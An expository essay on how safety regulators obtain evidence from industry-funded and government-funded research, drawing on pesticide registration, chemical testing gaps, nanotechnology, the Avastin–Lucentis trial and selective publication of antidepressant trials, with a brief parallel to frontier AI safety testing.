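# Government-Funded and Industry-Funded Research in the Safety Regulation of New Technologies

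## Where a safety regulator's evidence comes from

Safety regulators decide whether companies may sell or operate things that can hurt people, such as medicines, pesticides, cars and nuclear reactors. Most of their evidence comes from industry-funded research. Companies with a financial stake in the result pay for this research, and their own staff, a contract laboratory or a university carries it out. Governments also pay for safety research. Some regulators run laboratories or give out contracts and grants, and public research institutes do work that regulators later use. People have long disagreed about how much government-funded research regulators need, and on which questions, in nuclear power, chemicals and medicines. The same dispute has begun more recently in artificial intelligence.

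### One pesticide, from laboratory to ruling

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) licenses pesticides. On November 5, 2025, EPA (2025) announced that it had registered cyclobutrifluram, a new chemical that kills some fungi and nematodes (tiny worms that attack plant roots), for use on romaine lettuce, turf, ornamental plants, and cotton and soybean seed. Syngenta, the company behind it, needed both the registration, which is a licence to sell, and tolerances, which are legal limits on the residue in food. EPA explained the tolerances in the Federal Register (2025), the US government's daily journal of rules. By law, EPA may set a tolerance only if it finds "a reasonable certainty that no harm will result" from residues in food, in drinking water and around the home.

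The method for measuring the chemical in river water, one small piece of the file, reached EPA by the usual route. According to EPA's *Analytical method for Cyclobutrifluram (SYN549522) in water* (2025), Primera Analytical Solutions, a contract laboratory in New Jersey, wrote up the method in January 2021. Smithers, a contract laboratory in Massachusetts, then tried it on water from a nearby river and from its own well, and it worked on the first attempt. Syngenta sponsored and submitted both laboratories' reports. Two scientists at an EPA contractor reviewed them in April 2022, and an EPA chemist signed the review in March 2025. The agency accepted the method, but not the laboratories' way of working out the lowest concentration it could reliably measure.

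The Smithers report is titled "Independent Laboratory Validation", but "independent" there means only that a second laboratory did the work. Research is independent in the stricter sense when no party with a stake in the result controls the question, the work, the data or the publication, and neither report would meet that standard.

The health evidence mattered far more, and it too came from Syngenta. Health Canada's *Proposed Registration Decision PRD2025-06, Cyclobutrifluram* (2025), on the same chemical, lists dozens of company studies. Laboratories fed it to rats for 104 weeks and to mice for 80, gave it to pregnant rats and rabbits, and followed two generations of rats to see whether it harmed fertility. EPA read the studies, decided at what dose harm begins, and estimated how much people would take in. It used computer models to estimate a long-term groundwater concentration of 94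 parts per billion, assumed that farmers would treat every acre of the relevant crops, and concluded that infants, the most exposed group, would get 1.9% of the long-term dose it considers safe. It also set the lettuce limit at 0.06 parts per million, four times what Syngenta had asked for, because it counted a breakdown product that the company's calculation left out.

Two regulators then interpreted those experiments differently. EPA reported no treatment-related tumours in rats or mice and classed the chemical as not likely to cause cancer in people. Health Canada, apparently using the same two lifetime studies, reported liver tumours in male mice and thyroid tumours in rats at the highest doses. It considered the rat tumours of low concern, partly because they were few and the increase over untreated animals was not statistically significant. It thought the mouse tumours would probably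 appear only above a threshold dose. Health Canada also proposed approval.

A cancer study has only a few dozen animals in each group, so toxicologists use high doses to reveal effects that such a small group would otherwise miss. In the Environmental Protection Network's *EPN Comments on New Active Ingredient Cyclobutrifluram* (2025), former agency staff pointed out that the top dose in the rat study seemed to do the animals no harm, and asked why EPA called them "adequately challenged". In the final rule, EPA conceded that both species could have tolerated higher doses but kept its conclusion. It also declared the toxicity database complete, which left Syngenta with little reason to repeat the study at a higher dose.

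### Four ways to get a safety question answered

A regulator can do a study itself, pay someone else to do it, order the company to do it, or rely on published research.

EPA's pesticide office gets its evidence mostly by ordering manufacturers to produce it. In *Science in Regulation*, the law professor Wendy Wagner (2013) described how this works when the office re-examines older pesticides, as it must every 15 years. Staff go through the file, list what is missing and send the manufacturers a "data call-in", which obliges them to run the tests. The White House budget office reviews each call-in, which can add six months, and manufacturers sometimes negotiate over what they have to deliver. Still, EPA staff told Wagner that they had so far obtained clearance for all the data they thought necessary.

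In-house research suits questions that involve more than one company. A September 2026 entry in EPA's *Agriculture News and Alerts* announces a study in which the agency's own scientists screen drinking water for more than 1,000 potential contaminants, including medicines and PFAS, a large family of long-lasting fluorinated chemicals. No single company puts all of these in the water, so it isn't obvious which company EPA could order to do the testing.

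The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission gets much of its research by paying national laboratories and other contractors. Someone other than the regulator can also pay for research. Borst (2026), in *RFK Jr. pouring ‘huge amounts of money’ into glyphosate studies*, reported that the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) was funding new research on glyphosate, the weedkiller in Roundup. EPA, not HHS, regulates glyphosate, and Borst noted that the results would not necessarily change what EPA does. In September 2026 the two agencies signed an agreement meant to bring more evidence into EPA's review.

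EPA relies on published research to assess the main air pollutants. Staff synthesise the scientific literature and submit the result to an outside committee of scientists. This works because university researchers have studied smog and soot for decades. One EPA scientist suggested to Wagner that late-arriving studies never seem to change the agency's conclusions because it already has so many. Wagner found that staff review about one pollutant a year, while the pesticide office aims for 60 or 70 products.

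Glyphosate has been on sale since the 1970s and also has a large literature. EPA (2026) asked the public for peer-reviewed studies that its search had missed, and the National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences (NIEHS), a public research body, is reviewing the evidence on cancer and male fertility at the request of HHS. But few outsiders have reason to study a new chemical like cyclobutrifluram until a company starts selling it.

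### Who carries the burden of proof

Whether a regulator has to look for evidence depends largely on who loses if there is none. Under pre-market approval, the company loses, because it cannot sell its product without safety data, so it pays for the data. *Scientific and Legal Perspectives on Science Generated for Regulatory Activities* (Henry and Conrad, 2007) puts the number of tests that a prospective pesticide must undergo at more than 100, and EPA will not register the product without them. The same principle applies to medicines and reactors. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must reject a drug whose maker has not tested it adequately for safety, and an applicant for a reactor licence must satisfy the Nuclear Regulatory Commission that the plant will be safe.

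Industrial chemicals already in use in the United States come under a different arrangement, the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA). EPA's *Procedures for Chemical Risk Evaluation Under the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA)* (2024) describes the agency's task as determining whether a substance presents "an unreasonable risk of injury" to health or the environment. Manufacturers can generally keep selling a substance until EPA has made that finding and written a restriction, so missing evidence weakens the regulator's case without hurting the company.

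Under the Act, EPA can order manufacturers to test a chemical and can demand their unpublished safety studies. Companies had filed more than 50,000 studies by the time Henry and Conrad wrote. But the agency has to act first and decide which chemicals to ask about.

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration must justify each limit it sets on exposure at work, which can be slow. In a statement that Wagner quotes, the agency conceded that it had issued only 24 health rules on specific substances since its creation in 1970, with many thousands of chemicals still unregulated. Cumbersome rulemaking explains some of that, so the low number can't be attributed entirely to the burden of proof. The periodic re-review of pesticides falls somewhere in between. The manufacturer must supply data when the regulator calls for it, but its product usually stays on sale in the meantime.

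### What Good Laboratory Practice and peer review check

When companies produce the data, regulators want some assurance about how they did it. In 1976 the FDA proposed rules called Good Laboratory Practice (GLP) in response to problems in how drug makers conducted and reported their safety studies. The rules became final in 1978. The EPA followed in 1983 (McCarty, Borgert and Mihaich, 2012, *Information Quality in Regulatory Decision Making*), and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, wrote an international version so that a company can do a study once and submit it in many countries.

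GLP has three main parts. Each study needs a written protocol that states its aims and methods, the laboratory needs written procedures for collecting data, and a quality assurance system has to keep a record detailed enough for someone to review the study later. A regulator reading a GLP study can therefore be fairly confident that the laboratory followed its protocol, took the measurements it claims and reported them accurately.

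A study can follow GLP and still have a poor protocol. For cyclobutrifluram, Health Canada confirmed that the required studies followed GLP and internationally accepted protocols. But it judged the choice of doses inadequate in the study of pregnant rats, because the animals could have tolerated more than the top dose of 250 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day. It allowed for this weakness when it set its safety margins. EPA called the rat data adequate.

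Most studies in such a file are guideline studies, in which a laboratory follows a test method set by the regulator. The method often specifies the species, the number of animals and the organs to examine. Henry and Conrad call this "testing" and distinguish it from "research", in which a scientist designs an experiment to test a hypothesis, for example about how a chemical acts on hormones. Regulators can compare the results of guideline studies across hundreds of products, but the studies are designed to detect only the effects that the guideline covers. Exploratory academic work can find other effects, but it sometimes uses unvalidated methods, and academic laboratories seldom follow GLP.

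US and European regulators relied mainly on several GLP rodent studies when they concluded that current exposures to bisphenol A, an ingredient of hard plastics, left an adequate margin of safety. Critics objected that GLP was less rigorous than journal peer review and should not have decided the matter. McCarty and colleagues, most of whom worked as consultants, replied that the critics expected too much of peer review. A journal's reviewers consider whether a paper is interesting, whether its methods are described well enough for someone else to repeat them, and whether the data can support the conclusions. They do not inspect the laboratory, and they can miss fraud. *Science* published a striking paper on hormone-disrupting chemicals and retracted it the following year. US authorities eventually classed the paper as fraudulent, but it had already influenced regulation. Journals also prefer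 papers that report an effect, so studies that find none tend to go unpublished.

McCarty and colleagues conclude that neither system is enough to establish whether a study is sound. That seems right, because an audit will not catch a badly chosen dose and a referee will rarely catch an invented measurement. Company studies of pesticides mostly get an audit and a review by agency staff. EPA sends its general models and methods to outside scientists, but its staff told Wagner they could recall only one re-review of a conventional pesticide since 1996 in which the agency had consulted its outside panel.

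### The case for letting companies do the testing

There are good arguments for making the company that profits from a product pay to find out whether it is safe. If taxpayers bought the hundred-odd tests for each new pesticide, they would be subsidising product development, including products that never go on sale. EPA also has a heavy workload, with more than 1,000 pesticides to re-examine on its 15-year cycle in addition to any new ones.

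The company also knows its product best. It has the pure chemical, it knows which impurities its factory leaves in, and it employs people who have worked on the compound for years. An outside laboratory would have to get most of that from the company.

Henry and Conrad, writing from the American Chemistry Council, the industry's trade association, argue that GLP and the other federal quality rules often make regulatory studies more reliable than science done elsewhere. They add that academics also have stakes in their hypotheses and in how regulators use their findings, and that US administrative law gives an agency no basis for discounting a study because of who paid for it. The trade association has an interest in making this case, but regardless of who makes it, an inspector can check a GLP report against the laboratory's records, and few journal articles can be checked this way.

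This is most convincing where a guideline already covers the question, the company cannot sell until it answers, and the regulator has staff who can spot a weak study. Wagner accepts that agencies have to rely on company research in many programmes, but she found that this research is not subject to requirements that journals and government funders impose on other scientists. She recommended that companies disclose conflicts of interest and give the same access to data as those scientists.

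### Frontier AI and the three problems

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, including those their developers have not released. AI safety research is the study of how such models could cause harm and how to prevent it. A researcher might test whether a model can help someone build a weapon, or whether it deceives the people supervising it. The companies that build the models do much of this work. Two public bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the US Department of Commerce, also test the models, and AISI funds safety research. Neither was set up as a licensing authority, and AI has no long-established tests like the guideline tests for pesticides.

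A regulator that depends on companies for its evidence can run into three problems, and the cyclobutrifluram case shows signs of each. The first is an evidence gap, where nobody has adequately studied a safety question that matters to the decision, such as what the chemical does to rats over a lifetime at higher doses. The second is data access, where the evidence exists but the people who want to check it cannot see it. Wagner notes that under US pesticide law, outsiders cannot get a company's full data until EPA has ruled. The third is control, since whoever runs a study can shape what it finds, and Syngenta sponsored the experiments on which its own licence depended.

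## Safety questions that companies have little reason to study

A regulator may have no answer to a safety question because too little research has been done, because scientists have studied the question well and are still unsure, or because a company has the answer and hasn't shared it. More research helps with the first problem, which is an evidence gap, but much less with the second. The third calls for disclosure.

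Wagner (1997), in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products*, separates questions that science cannot answer from "preventable" uncertainty, which exists because nobody paid for the tests. A laboratory would have to dose three million animals and compare them with three million others to show with 95% confidence that a chemical causes cancer in fewer than one animal in a million, so no laboratory will ever do it. But in 1984 a national committee listed 33 ordinary laboratory tests that give a very rough estimate of a chemical's hazard, sometimes only within several orders of magnitude. One or two of them are enough for a first screening. Even though the estimates are rough, a chemical that has had none of these tests has an evidence gap that a thoroughly tested one does not.

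### Why companies do too little safety research

The National Research Council's *Revitalizing Nuclear Safety Research* (1986) gives three reasons why companies in any industry tend to do less research than would be best for society.

One reason companies have little incentive to study some safety questions is that they can spend years on a study and learn nothing they can use. Wagner describes a further problem with safety research. Customers mostly assume that products are already safe, so a good result adds few sales and a bad one makes the product harder to sell. The incentive was even weaker in the American nuclear industry of 1986. Nobody had ordered a new plant for almost a decade and utilities had cancelled dozens, so reactor makers could not expect future sales to repay them for safety research.

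Companies also have little reason to study a safety question when rivals would share the benefits. If one manufacturer tests a widely made solvent and finds it safe, every other manufacturer of that solvent benefits without paying. This should matter less for a patented pesticide or medicine, since one company gets most of the sales. Companies can also share the cost of research. American utilities did so through a joint research institute, although some state commissions that regulate electricity prices limited how much money it could raise from customers.

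The last explanation is that some research costs more than one company can afford. The Council thought that only a handful of the larger utilities could make sizable research investments. Cost is a much weaker explanation for the lack of basic chemical testing. In 1998, industry estimated that testing 2,800 major chemicals would cost $500 million to $700 million, according to *Industry to Test 2,800 Major Chemicals for Health, Environmental Effects*, an announcement by the Environmental Defense Fund, an American advocacy group. That is about $180,000 to $250,000 per chemical, and companies were making or importing at least a million pounds of each one every year. A full cancer study cost $2 million to $4 million in the mid-1990s, but many chemicals had not had even the cheaper tests.

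The way companies organise themselves can also leave hazards unstudied. Wagner draws on a study of nine manufacturers that split design work among departments, so managers could wrongly assume that someone else had checked for hazards. A manager who puts off a safety study may also have changed jobs by the time anyone falls ill.

Companies do sometimes study safety voluntarily. The Council describes "defensive research", which nuclear companies did because they expected the regulator to raise an issue and wanted to have an answer ready. Companies presumably do more of this research when they think the regulator is more likely to ask.

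### When a company is better off not knowing

These three reasons explain why a company might not bother to look for a hazard. Wagner argues that US law also gives companies a reason to avoid looking.

A person who develops cancer decades after using a product and sues the manufacturer must show that the product more likely than not caused the disease. That takes scientific studies, and the manufacturer is usually in the best position to do them. If it does none, the case will probably fail for lack of evidence. If it does a study and finds a hazard, the plaintiff can use the finding as evidence. The company may also have to report the finding to EPA, which can respond by demanding more tests or restricting sales. Even an exemplary testing programme does not reliably protect a company from lawsuits. Wagner concludes that it is rational for many manufacturers to avoid learning whether their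 products are harmful.

Shavell's *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (1992) models a company that does not know how dangerous its activity is and can pay to find out. The model predicts that the company will seek the socially optimal amount of information under strict liability, where it pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was. Under negligence, where it pays only if it was careless, the result depends on the details of the rule.

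Suppose a chemical has a one in ten chance of causing $100 million of harm, and a $20 million filter would prevent all of it. Without more information, the filter is not worth fitting, because the expected harm is only $10 million. But if a $2 million test would reveal whether the chemical is dangerous, the company could fit the filter only if needed. The expected cost would then be $4 million, with $2 million for the test and an average of $2 million for the filter. Testing would save $6 million on average, so a company that must pay for all the harm would run the test.

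But suppose that victims can win only if a study shows that the chemical harmed them. If nobody else will ever do that study, the company expects to pay $4 million if it tests and nothing if it doesn't. With these numbers, it will test only if it thinks there is more than a 40% chance that someone else will do the research. Wagner objects that Shavell assumed victims had other sources of information, which she thinks they lack for most chemicals.

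Whether Shavell or Wagner is right depends on the kind of harm. Shavell's reasoning works well when the cause is obvious, as when a machine cuts off someone's hand. Wagner accepts that her argument may not apply to injuries that appear immediately, or to very rare diseases that doctors can trace to a single substance. Her argument is strongest for common diseases that take years to appear and have many possible causes, which are also the ones a regulator most needs studies to detect.

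Insurance can weaken the incentive further. *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk* (Bajtelsmit and Thistle, 2014) extends Shavell's model to people who dislike risk and can buy liability insurance. If they learn how dangerous their activity is, they risk finding that it is expensive to insure, but if they stay uninformed, they can buy insurance at an average price. Bajtelsmit and Thistle show that the information can therefore leave them worse off, even if it is free.

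Disclosure laws can also discourage companies from studying their products' risks. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2006) presents a model in which companies learn more about these risks if they are allowed to withhold bad results. Once a company has the information, however, consumers are better off if it must disclose it. Under strict liability, mandatory and voluntary disclosure lead to the same outcome.

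In theory, companies have a motive to avoid learning about harms, but it is hard to tell how much of the missing research is due to this. Wagner's main evidence is that manufacturers have tested so few chemicals, which could also be because testing was simply unprofitable. She notes that nobody appeared to have measured how liability rules affect testing for slow-acting harms.

### How much was missing for industrial chemicals

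The 1984 National Academies committee compared seven groups of chemicals and found that medicines were the best tested and industrial chemicals the worst. According to Wagner's summary of its figures, there was no toxicity information for 25% of the substances used in drugs and 38% of those used in pesticides, compared with 76% to 82% of industrial chemicals. Companies had to test many drugs and pesticides before selling them. Industrial chemicals produced in large amounts were no better tested than the rest.

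EPA did its own survey in 1998. It looked at roughly 2,800 chemicals that companies made in or imported into the United States in amounts of at least a million pounds a year, and searched for public data on six basic topics:

- poisoning from a single dose
- harm from repeated doses
- effects on reproduction and development
- genetic mutations
- harm to wildlife
- what happens to the chemical in the environment

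EPA's *Status and Future Directions of the High Production Volume Challenge Program* reports that 43% of high production volume chemicals had no public data in any of six basic categories of health and environmental information, and only 7% had data in all six.

EPA then asked manufacturers to fill the data gaps voluntarily. By July 2004, companies had agreed to sponsor 2,222 chemicals, which meant publishing the existing data and proposing tests for whatever was missing. They handed over or summarised more than 11,000 existing studies, 59% of which had not been public when the programme began, and proposed new tests for fewer than 10% of the topics.

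The 43% figure therefore overstates the evidence gap, because it reflected only publicly available studies, and many of the "missing" studies were in company files. Besides supplying old studies, companies put 81% of the chemicals covered by test plans into groups with similar structures and used data on one member of a group to estimate the effects of another. Whether these estimates close a gap depends on how similar the chemicals really are.

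About 330 eligible chemicals still had no sponsor in 2004. In its final assessment, the Environmental Defense Fund credited the programme with publishing basic data on more chemicals, in much less time, than any earlier effort. It also pointed out that because the programme was voluntary, EPA could do little about companies that stayed out, submitted data late or sent in poor work.

Since 2007, a European Union law called REACH has required manufacturers and importers of chemicals to produce safety data themselves. In 2016 the US Congress amended the Toxic Substances Control Act and gave EPA a quicker way to order tests. The amended Act still sets no minimum amount of data for a new chemical, as *A science-based agenda for health-protective chemical assessments and decisions* (Woodruff, Rayasam and colleagues, 2023) notes. This statement by academics, officials and campaigners also says that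 most chemicals on the market still lack enough data to identify their harms.

### Nanotechnology and the wrong kind of safety budget

Public money does not automatically fill gaps in safety research, as nanotechnology shows. In the 2000s, the US government spent heavily on materials engineered at a scale of billionths of a metre. Particles this small can behave differently from larger pieces of the same substance, so existing toxicity data might not apply to them.

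The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, looked at the safety part of this spending in *Nanotechnology* (2008). Agencies had reported spending $37.7 million in 2006 on research mainly about health and environmental risks, about 3% of the $1.3 billion nanotechnology research budget. GAO checked the 119 projects and found that 22 were not mainly about those risks. Some were about using nanotechnology to clean up pollution.

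A National Research Council committee then reviewed the government's safety research plan in *Review of the Federal Strategy for Nanotechnology-Related Environmental, Health, and Safety Research* (2009). The committee said the plan lacked clear goals and a way to measure progress. Agencies had largely listed the projects they were already funding and sorted them under headings. The committee thought this made the coverage look better than it was, since studies of how to use nanomaterials in medicine do not necessarily show what happens to a factory worker who breathes them in.

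Safety spending had grown to about $120 million a year by 2012, when the Council returned to the subject and still found little progress on some questions, including the effects of swallowing nanomaterials. Regulators have since asked companies for more information. In 2017, EPA introduced a one-time reporting rule for nanoscale chemicals, under which companies report what they already know but do not have to run new tests. Since 2020, the EU has required specific safety information on nanoscale forms of substances registered under REACH.

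### Avastin and Lucentis

Wet macular degeneration is an eye disease in which leaking blood vessels destroy central vision. In the mid-2000s, doctors could treat it with either of two Genentech drugs, Avastin and Lucentis, which both block a protein that makes blood vessels grow. The FDA approved Avastin for bowel cancer in 2004 and Lucentis for the eye disease in 2006. Some eye doctors had started injecting small amounts of Avastin before Lucentis was available. Many kept doing so because a pharmacy could divide one vial of the cancer drug into many doses at about $50 each, while a dose of Lucentis cost about $2,000.

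Patients and insurers stood to benefit from knowing whether Avastin, the cheap drug, was as good and as safe as Lucentis. Genentech could easily have afforded a trial and would not have had to share the benefits with a rival. But if the drugs turned out to be equally good, it stood to lose sales of Lucentis to a product that earned it a fortieth as much. If Lucentis turned out to be better, some doctors who were using Avastin might have switched back, but that gain was small compared with the risk. Genentech had also not applied to sell Avastin for use in the eye, so the FDA had no application for which it could demand the data.

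The National Eye Institute, a US government body, paid for the comparison instead. In the Comparison of Age-Related Macular Degeneration Treatments Trials (CATT), researchers randomly assigned 1,208 patients at 44 centres to one of four groups. One group got Lucentis every month and another got Avastin every month. The other two groups, one for each drug, had monthly check-ups and got injections only when they needed them. Before the trial, the researchers decided to count the drugs as equivalent if the difference after a year was reliably smaller than five letters on an eye chart.

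The CATT Research Group reported the first-year results in *Ranibizumab and Bevacizumab for Neovascular Age-Related Macular Degeneration* (2011), which uses the drugs' generic names:

| Treatment | Average gain after one year |
|---|---|
| Lucentis every month | 8.5 letters |
| Avastin every month | 8.0 letters |
| Lucentis as needed | 6.8 letters |
| Avastin as needed | 5.9 letters |

The two drugs were equivalent on either schedule. For a year of monthly treatment, Lucentis cost about $23,400 per patient and Avastin cost $595.

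The safety results were less clear. Similar numbers of patients died or had heart attacks or strokes on each drug, but 24.1% of patients on Avastin had a serious medical event, usually one that put them in hospital, compared with 19.0% on Lucentis. The extra events were spread over many illnesses that doctors had not previously linked to this type of drug, so they could have been chance, and CATT was too small to settle the question. *Systemic safety of bevacizumab versus ranibizumab for neovascular age-related macular degeneration* (Moja et al., 2014) later pooled nine trials without industry sponsorship, covering 3,665 patients, and found no clear difference in deaths or serious events. Some doubt about rare harms remains even after several good studies.

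### What regulators do while the evidence is missing

Regulators often have to decide before the relevant research has been done, and one option is to add a safety margin for what isn't known. Toxicologists commonly take the highest dose that did no harm to animals and divide it by 10 because people may be more sensitive than animals, then by 10 again because some people are more sensitive than others. If an important study is missing, they can divide again by up to 10. If the highest harmless dose in animals were 10 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day, the limit for people would be 0.1 milligrams per kilogram a day, or 0.01 with a further factor of 10 for the missing study.

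The extra factor also gives the company a reason to do the missing study, since a reassuring result could raise the limit tenfold. Woodruff and colleagues want EPA to use such factors more widely for this purpose. However, the number 10 is a convention, and nobody can know whether it is large enough to cover an effect that hasn't been studied.

Regulators can also approve a product on condition that the company supplies the evidence later. The FDA does this for some medicines that treat serious diseases, and the EPA does it for some pesticides. The condition is useful only if the regulator checks that the company has met it. In *Pesticides* (2013), the GAO found that the EPA had no reliable system for tracking whether companies had submitted the required data.

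The regulator can also wait. Delaying a new medicine protects patients from an unknown danger but also keeps a useful treatment from them. If an industrial chemical is already on sale, people continue to be exposed to it while the regulator waits. By 1987 the US government had itself completed cancer studies on only 308 of the 594 substances that agencies had nominated, and Wagner reports that each study took about six to eight years.

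The riskiest choice is to treat a lack of evidence of harm as evidence of safety. Regulators rarely say they are doing this, but a law has the same effect if it lets an untested product stay on sale on the same terms as one that has passed its tests. Chemists first synthesised polychlorinated biphenyls (PCBs), a family of industrial chemicals, in 1881. Woodruff and colleagues report that by the 1930s there was evidence that PCBs harmed exposed workers, yet industry used them widely until the late 1970s.

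As a partial substitute for testing new industrial chemicals, EPA uses computer models that predict a chemical's toxicity from test results for similar molecules. GAO's *Chemical Regulation* (2005) reports that EPA, relying on limited validation studies, considered these models more likely to produce a false alarm than to miss a hazard. GAO warned that the models were not always accurate, especially for general health effects. They also work only if a suitable similar chemical exists.

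### Why regulators cannot simply order the research

One objection to publicly funding this research is that regulators can make companies study these questions, so taxpayers need not pay for it.

Requiring companies to do the research often works. The EPA can insist on its standard pesticide tests because it knows which tests it wants, who must do them and what happens if the company refuses. In nuclear power, the National Research Council reports, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission directed the industry to study the reliability of relief valves, which release excess pressure from a reactor, and to reassess a whole family of reactors built by Babcock & Wilcox. The Council thought the Commission should use this power more, as long as the Commission's staff could see the raw data and had the expertise to judge them.

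The law can require a regulator to have evidence about a chemical before it can order companies to test it. Under the original Toxic Substances Control Act, EPA could require tests only after finding that a chemical might present an unreasonable risk, or that companies made it in large quantities and people or the environment might be substantially exposed. EPA also had to show that existing data were insufficient and that testing was necessary. GAO found that by 2005, EPA had required tests for fewer than 200 of the 62,000 chemicals on the market when EPA began its reviews in 1979.

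The 2016 amendments were supposed to make this easier. In March 2022, EPA used its new power to order seven companies to test whether long-term exposure to 1,1,2-trichloroethane, a solvent used in making plastics, harmed reproduction in birds. An industry group sued, and in July 2024 a federal appeals court threw out the order in an opinion by Judge Henderson (2024). According to E&E News' *DC Circuit tosses EPA chemical test orders*, the court held that EPA had not provided substantial evidence that the test was necessary. Bloomberg Law's *Industry Wins First Case Fighting EPA’s Chemical Test Authority* (2024) adds that EPA could not later justify the order with information that was not public when the order was issued. The ruling sent the matter back to EPA and left its power to order tests in place, but more than two years after the order, EPA still had no enforceable demand for the study.

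A regulator also needs a suitable company to order a study from. Genentech had completed every test the FDA required for Lucentis, and the missing study would have compared the drug with Avastin in a use for which Genentech was not seeking approval.

The hardest case is when too little is known to specify what industry should do. The Council accepted that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission must then pay for research itself. Nanotechnology was in that position in the 2000s. Scientists had not settled whether to measure the dose of a nanomaterial by weight, number of particles or surface area, so two laboratories following the same vague instruction could easily have produced results that nobody could compare. Regulators face a similar difficulty with frontier AI, where many of the tests are new. Someone has to develop a reliable test before a regulator can require it, and a company that pays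 for that work may help create an obligation for itself while its rivals get the method for free.

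## Safety data that regulators or outside scientists cannot see

When the EPA asked chemical manufacturers for basic safety data after 1998, the companies turned over thousands of studies they had never published. Regulators and scientists needed to see this research, though nobody needed to repeat it. They can check a study more thoroughly when the company shows them more of it.

### Four levels of access

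A company can let someone check its work by showing them a summary of a study, the full report, the raw data or the product itself.

| What the checker gets | What the checker can find out |
|---|---|
| The company's summary | Which studies the company says it did and what it concluded |
| The full report | Whether the design was sound and the conclusions follow from the reported results |
| The raw data on each animal or patient | Whether the reported results are correct and whether another analysis gives a different answer |
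| The product itself | Whether a new experiment gives the same result or finds something the company never looked for |

A summary is of little use to someone who suspects that a laboratory has misread its own study. In *Non-disclosure of developmental neurotoxicity studies obstructs the safety assessment of pesticides*, Mie and Rudén (2023) looked at studies of how pesticides affect the developing brains of rats. For six pesticides, they could compare the dose the laboratory considered harmless to the pups with the dose regulators chose after their own review. The regulators' dose was lower for four of the six.

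Raw data can reveal problems that a careful reader of the report would miss. Mie, Rudén and Grandjean (2018), in *Safety of Safety Evaluation of Pesticides*, re-examined the measurements from a company-sponsored study of the insecticide chlorpyrifos. They found changes in the size of one part of the brain at every dose, which the laboratory's summary had not reported.

Anyone can buy the weedkiller Roundup, but US and EU law lets manufacturers keep the exact formula confidential. Benbrook, Perry and colleagues (2021) point out in *Novel strategies and new tools to curtail the health effects of pesticides* that the main safety tests almost always use the nearly pure active ingredient. Farmers spray a mixture that often contains surfactants, soap-like chemicals that help the active ingredient get into the plant and can also help it get through skin. A scientist who tests the mixture and finds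 an effect may have trouble telling which ingredient caused it. Developers of AI models can likewise let outsiders use a model without showing them how they made it.

### What the FDA's files showed about antidepressants

In 2008 the psychiatrist Erick Turner and colleagues used FDA files to check what doctors had been reading about antidepressants. Companies must tell the FDA about every trial they intend to use to get a drug approved, so its files include trials that never reached a journal. Turner's group took 74 trials of 12 drugs, with 12,564 patients, and looked for a published version of each. The counts in *Reporting bias in medical research*, a later review, give this picture:

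| FDA's verdict on the trial | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Unpublished | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 37 | 0 | 1 | 38 |
| Negative or questionable | 11 | 3 | 22 | 36 |

Of the 51 published trials, 48, or 94%, appeared positive. In the FDA's files, only 38 of 74 were positive, or 51%. The published trials also made the drugs look about a third more effective than the FDA's data did.

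Most of the difference came from trials that nobody published, but some came from how researchers wrote up the others. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy*, which covers a larger set of 105 trials, reports that some papers left out unfavourable outcomes or swapped the main outcome for a secondary one. Either practice can make an ineffective drug look effective. If a trial measures ten unrelated outcomes, each with a 5% chance of looking significant by luck, there is a 40% chance that at least one will. Readers can spot the swap only if they know which outcome the researchers chose in advance.

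The FDA does know, because it has the protocol, the plan that names the main outcome before the trial starts. It also has the patients' results, so its statisticians can calculate that outcome themselves and rarely need to repeat a trial. Repeating these 74 would have meant recruiting another 12,564 people with depression and giving many of them a placebo, mostly to answer a question that the existing data could answer. But re-analysis works only if the company measured the right thing. It could not have shown whether Avastin was as good as Lucentis for eye disease, because Genentech had no trial comparing them.

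Reporting has improved since then. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, repeated the comparison for four newer antidepressants. Journals published all 15 positive trials with conclusions that matched the FDA's. They did the same for 7 of the 15 negative trials, a much larger share than for the older drugs. The published papers still exaggerated the benefit, but by about half as much as before. The improvement may be partly because journals and the US government began requiring companies to register trials publicly in the time between the two groups of drugs. Neither comparison measured how well companies reported side effects.

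Outside scientists do not automatically get the data the FDA holds. *Initial Severity and Antidepressant Benefits* used the agency's reviews of six antidepressants, which the researchers had to obtain through a freedom-of-information request. The documents they received left out the average improvement in nine trials, none of which had shown a significant benefit. The researchers found four of the missing averages on a company website.

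Withheld data can change a review's conclusions. Roche kept some of its trial data on Tamiflu, a flu medicine, from independent reviewers for several years. Mie and Rudén write that when the reviewers included the data, the evidence no longer supported the claim that Tamiflu prevented serious complications.

### Pesticide studies that companies gave to the US but not the EU

A regulator cannot re-analyse a study if it doesn't know the study exists. EU law requires a company applying for approval of a pesticide to report every safety study it has done, including those the law did not require. Mie and Rudén checked whether companies had reported their developmental neurotoxicity studies, in which a laboratory doses female rats during pregnancy and nursing, then examines the brains and behaviour of their pups.

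They found 35 such studies that companies had submitted to EPA, for pesticides whose EU applications they could also read. Nine of the 35 (26%) were missing from the most recent EU application. Bayer and Syngenta had each sponsored three of the nine.

Three of the missing studies affected European decisions once regulators obtained them:

- **Abamectin:** Syngenta had done a study in 2005 and repeated it in 2007. European regulators eventually used it to lower the safety limits, which meant restricting some uses, such as on apples. They renewed the approval with those changes in 2023.
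- **Ethoprophos:** Bayer's 2004 study contributed to the EU's decision in 2019 not to renew the approval.
- **Pymetrozine:** Syngenta's 2003 study contributed to a formal classification of the chemical as suspected of harming reproduction.

Four other studies could still affect safety limits or hazard classifications, and one made no difference to them. Mie and Rudén had too little information about the last study to judge its effect.

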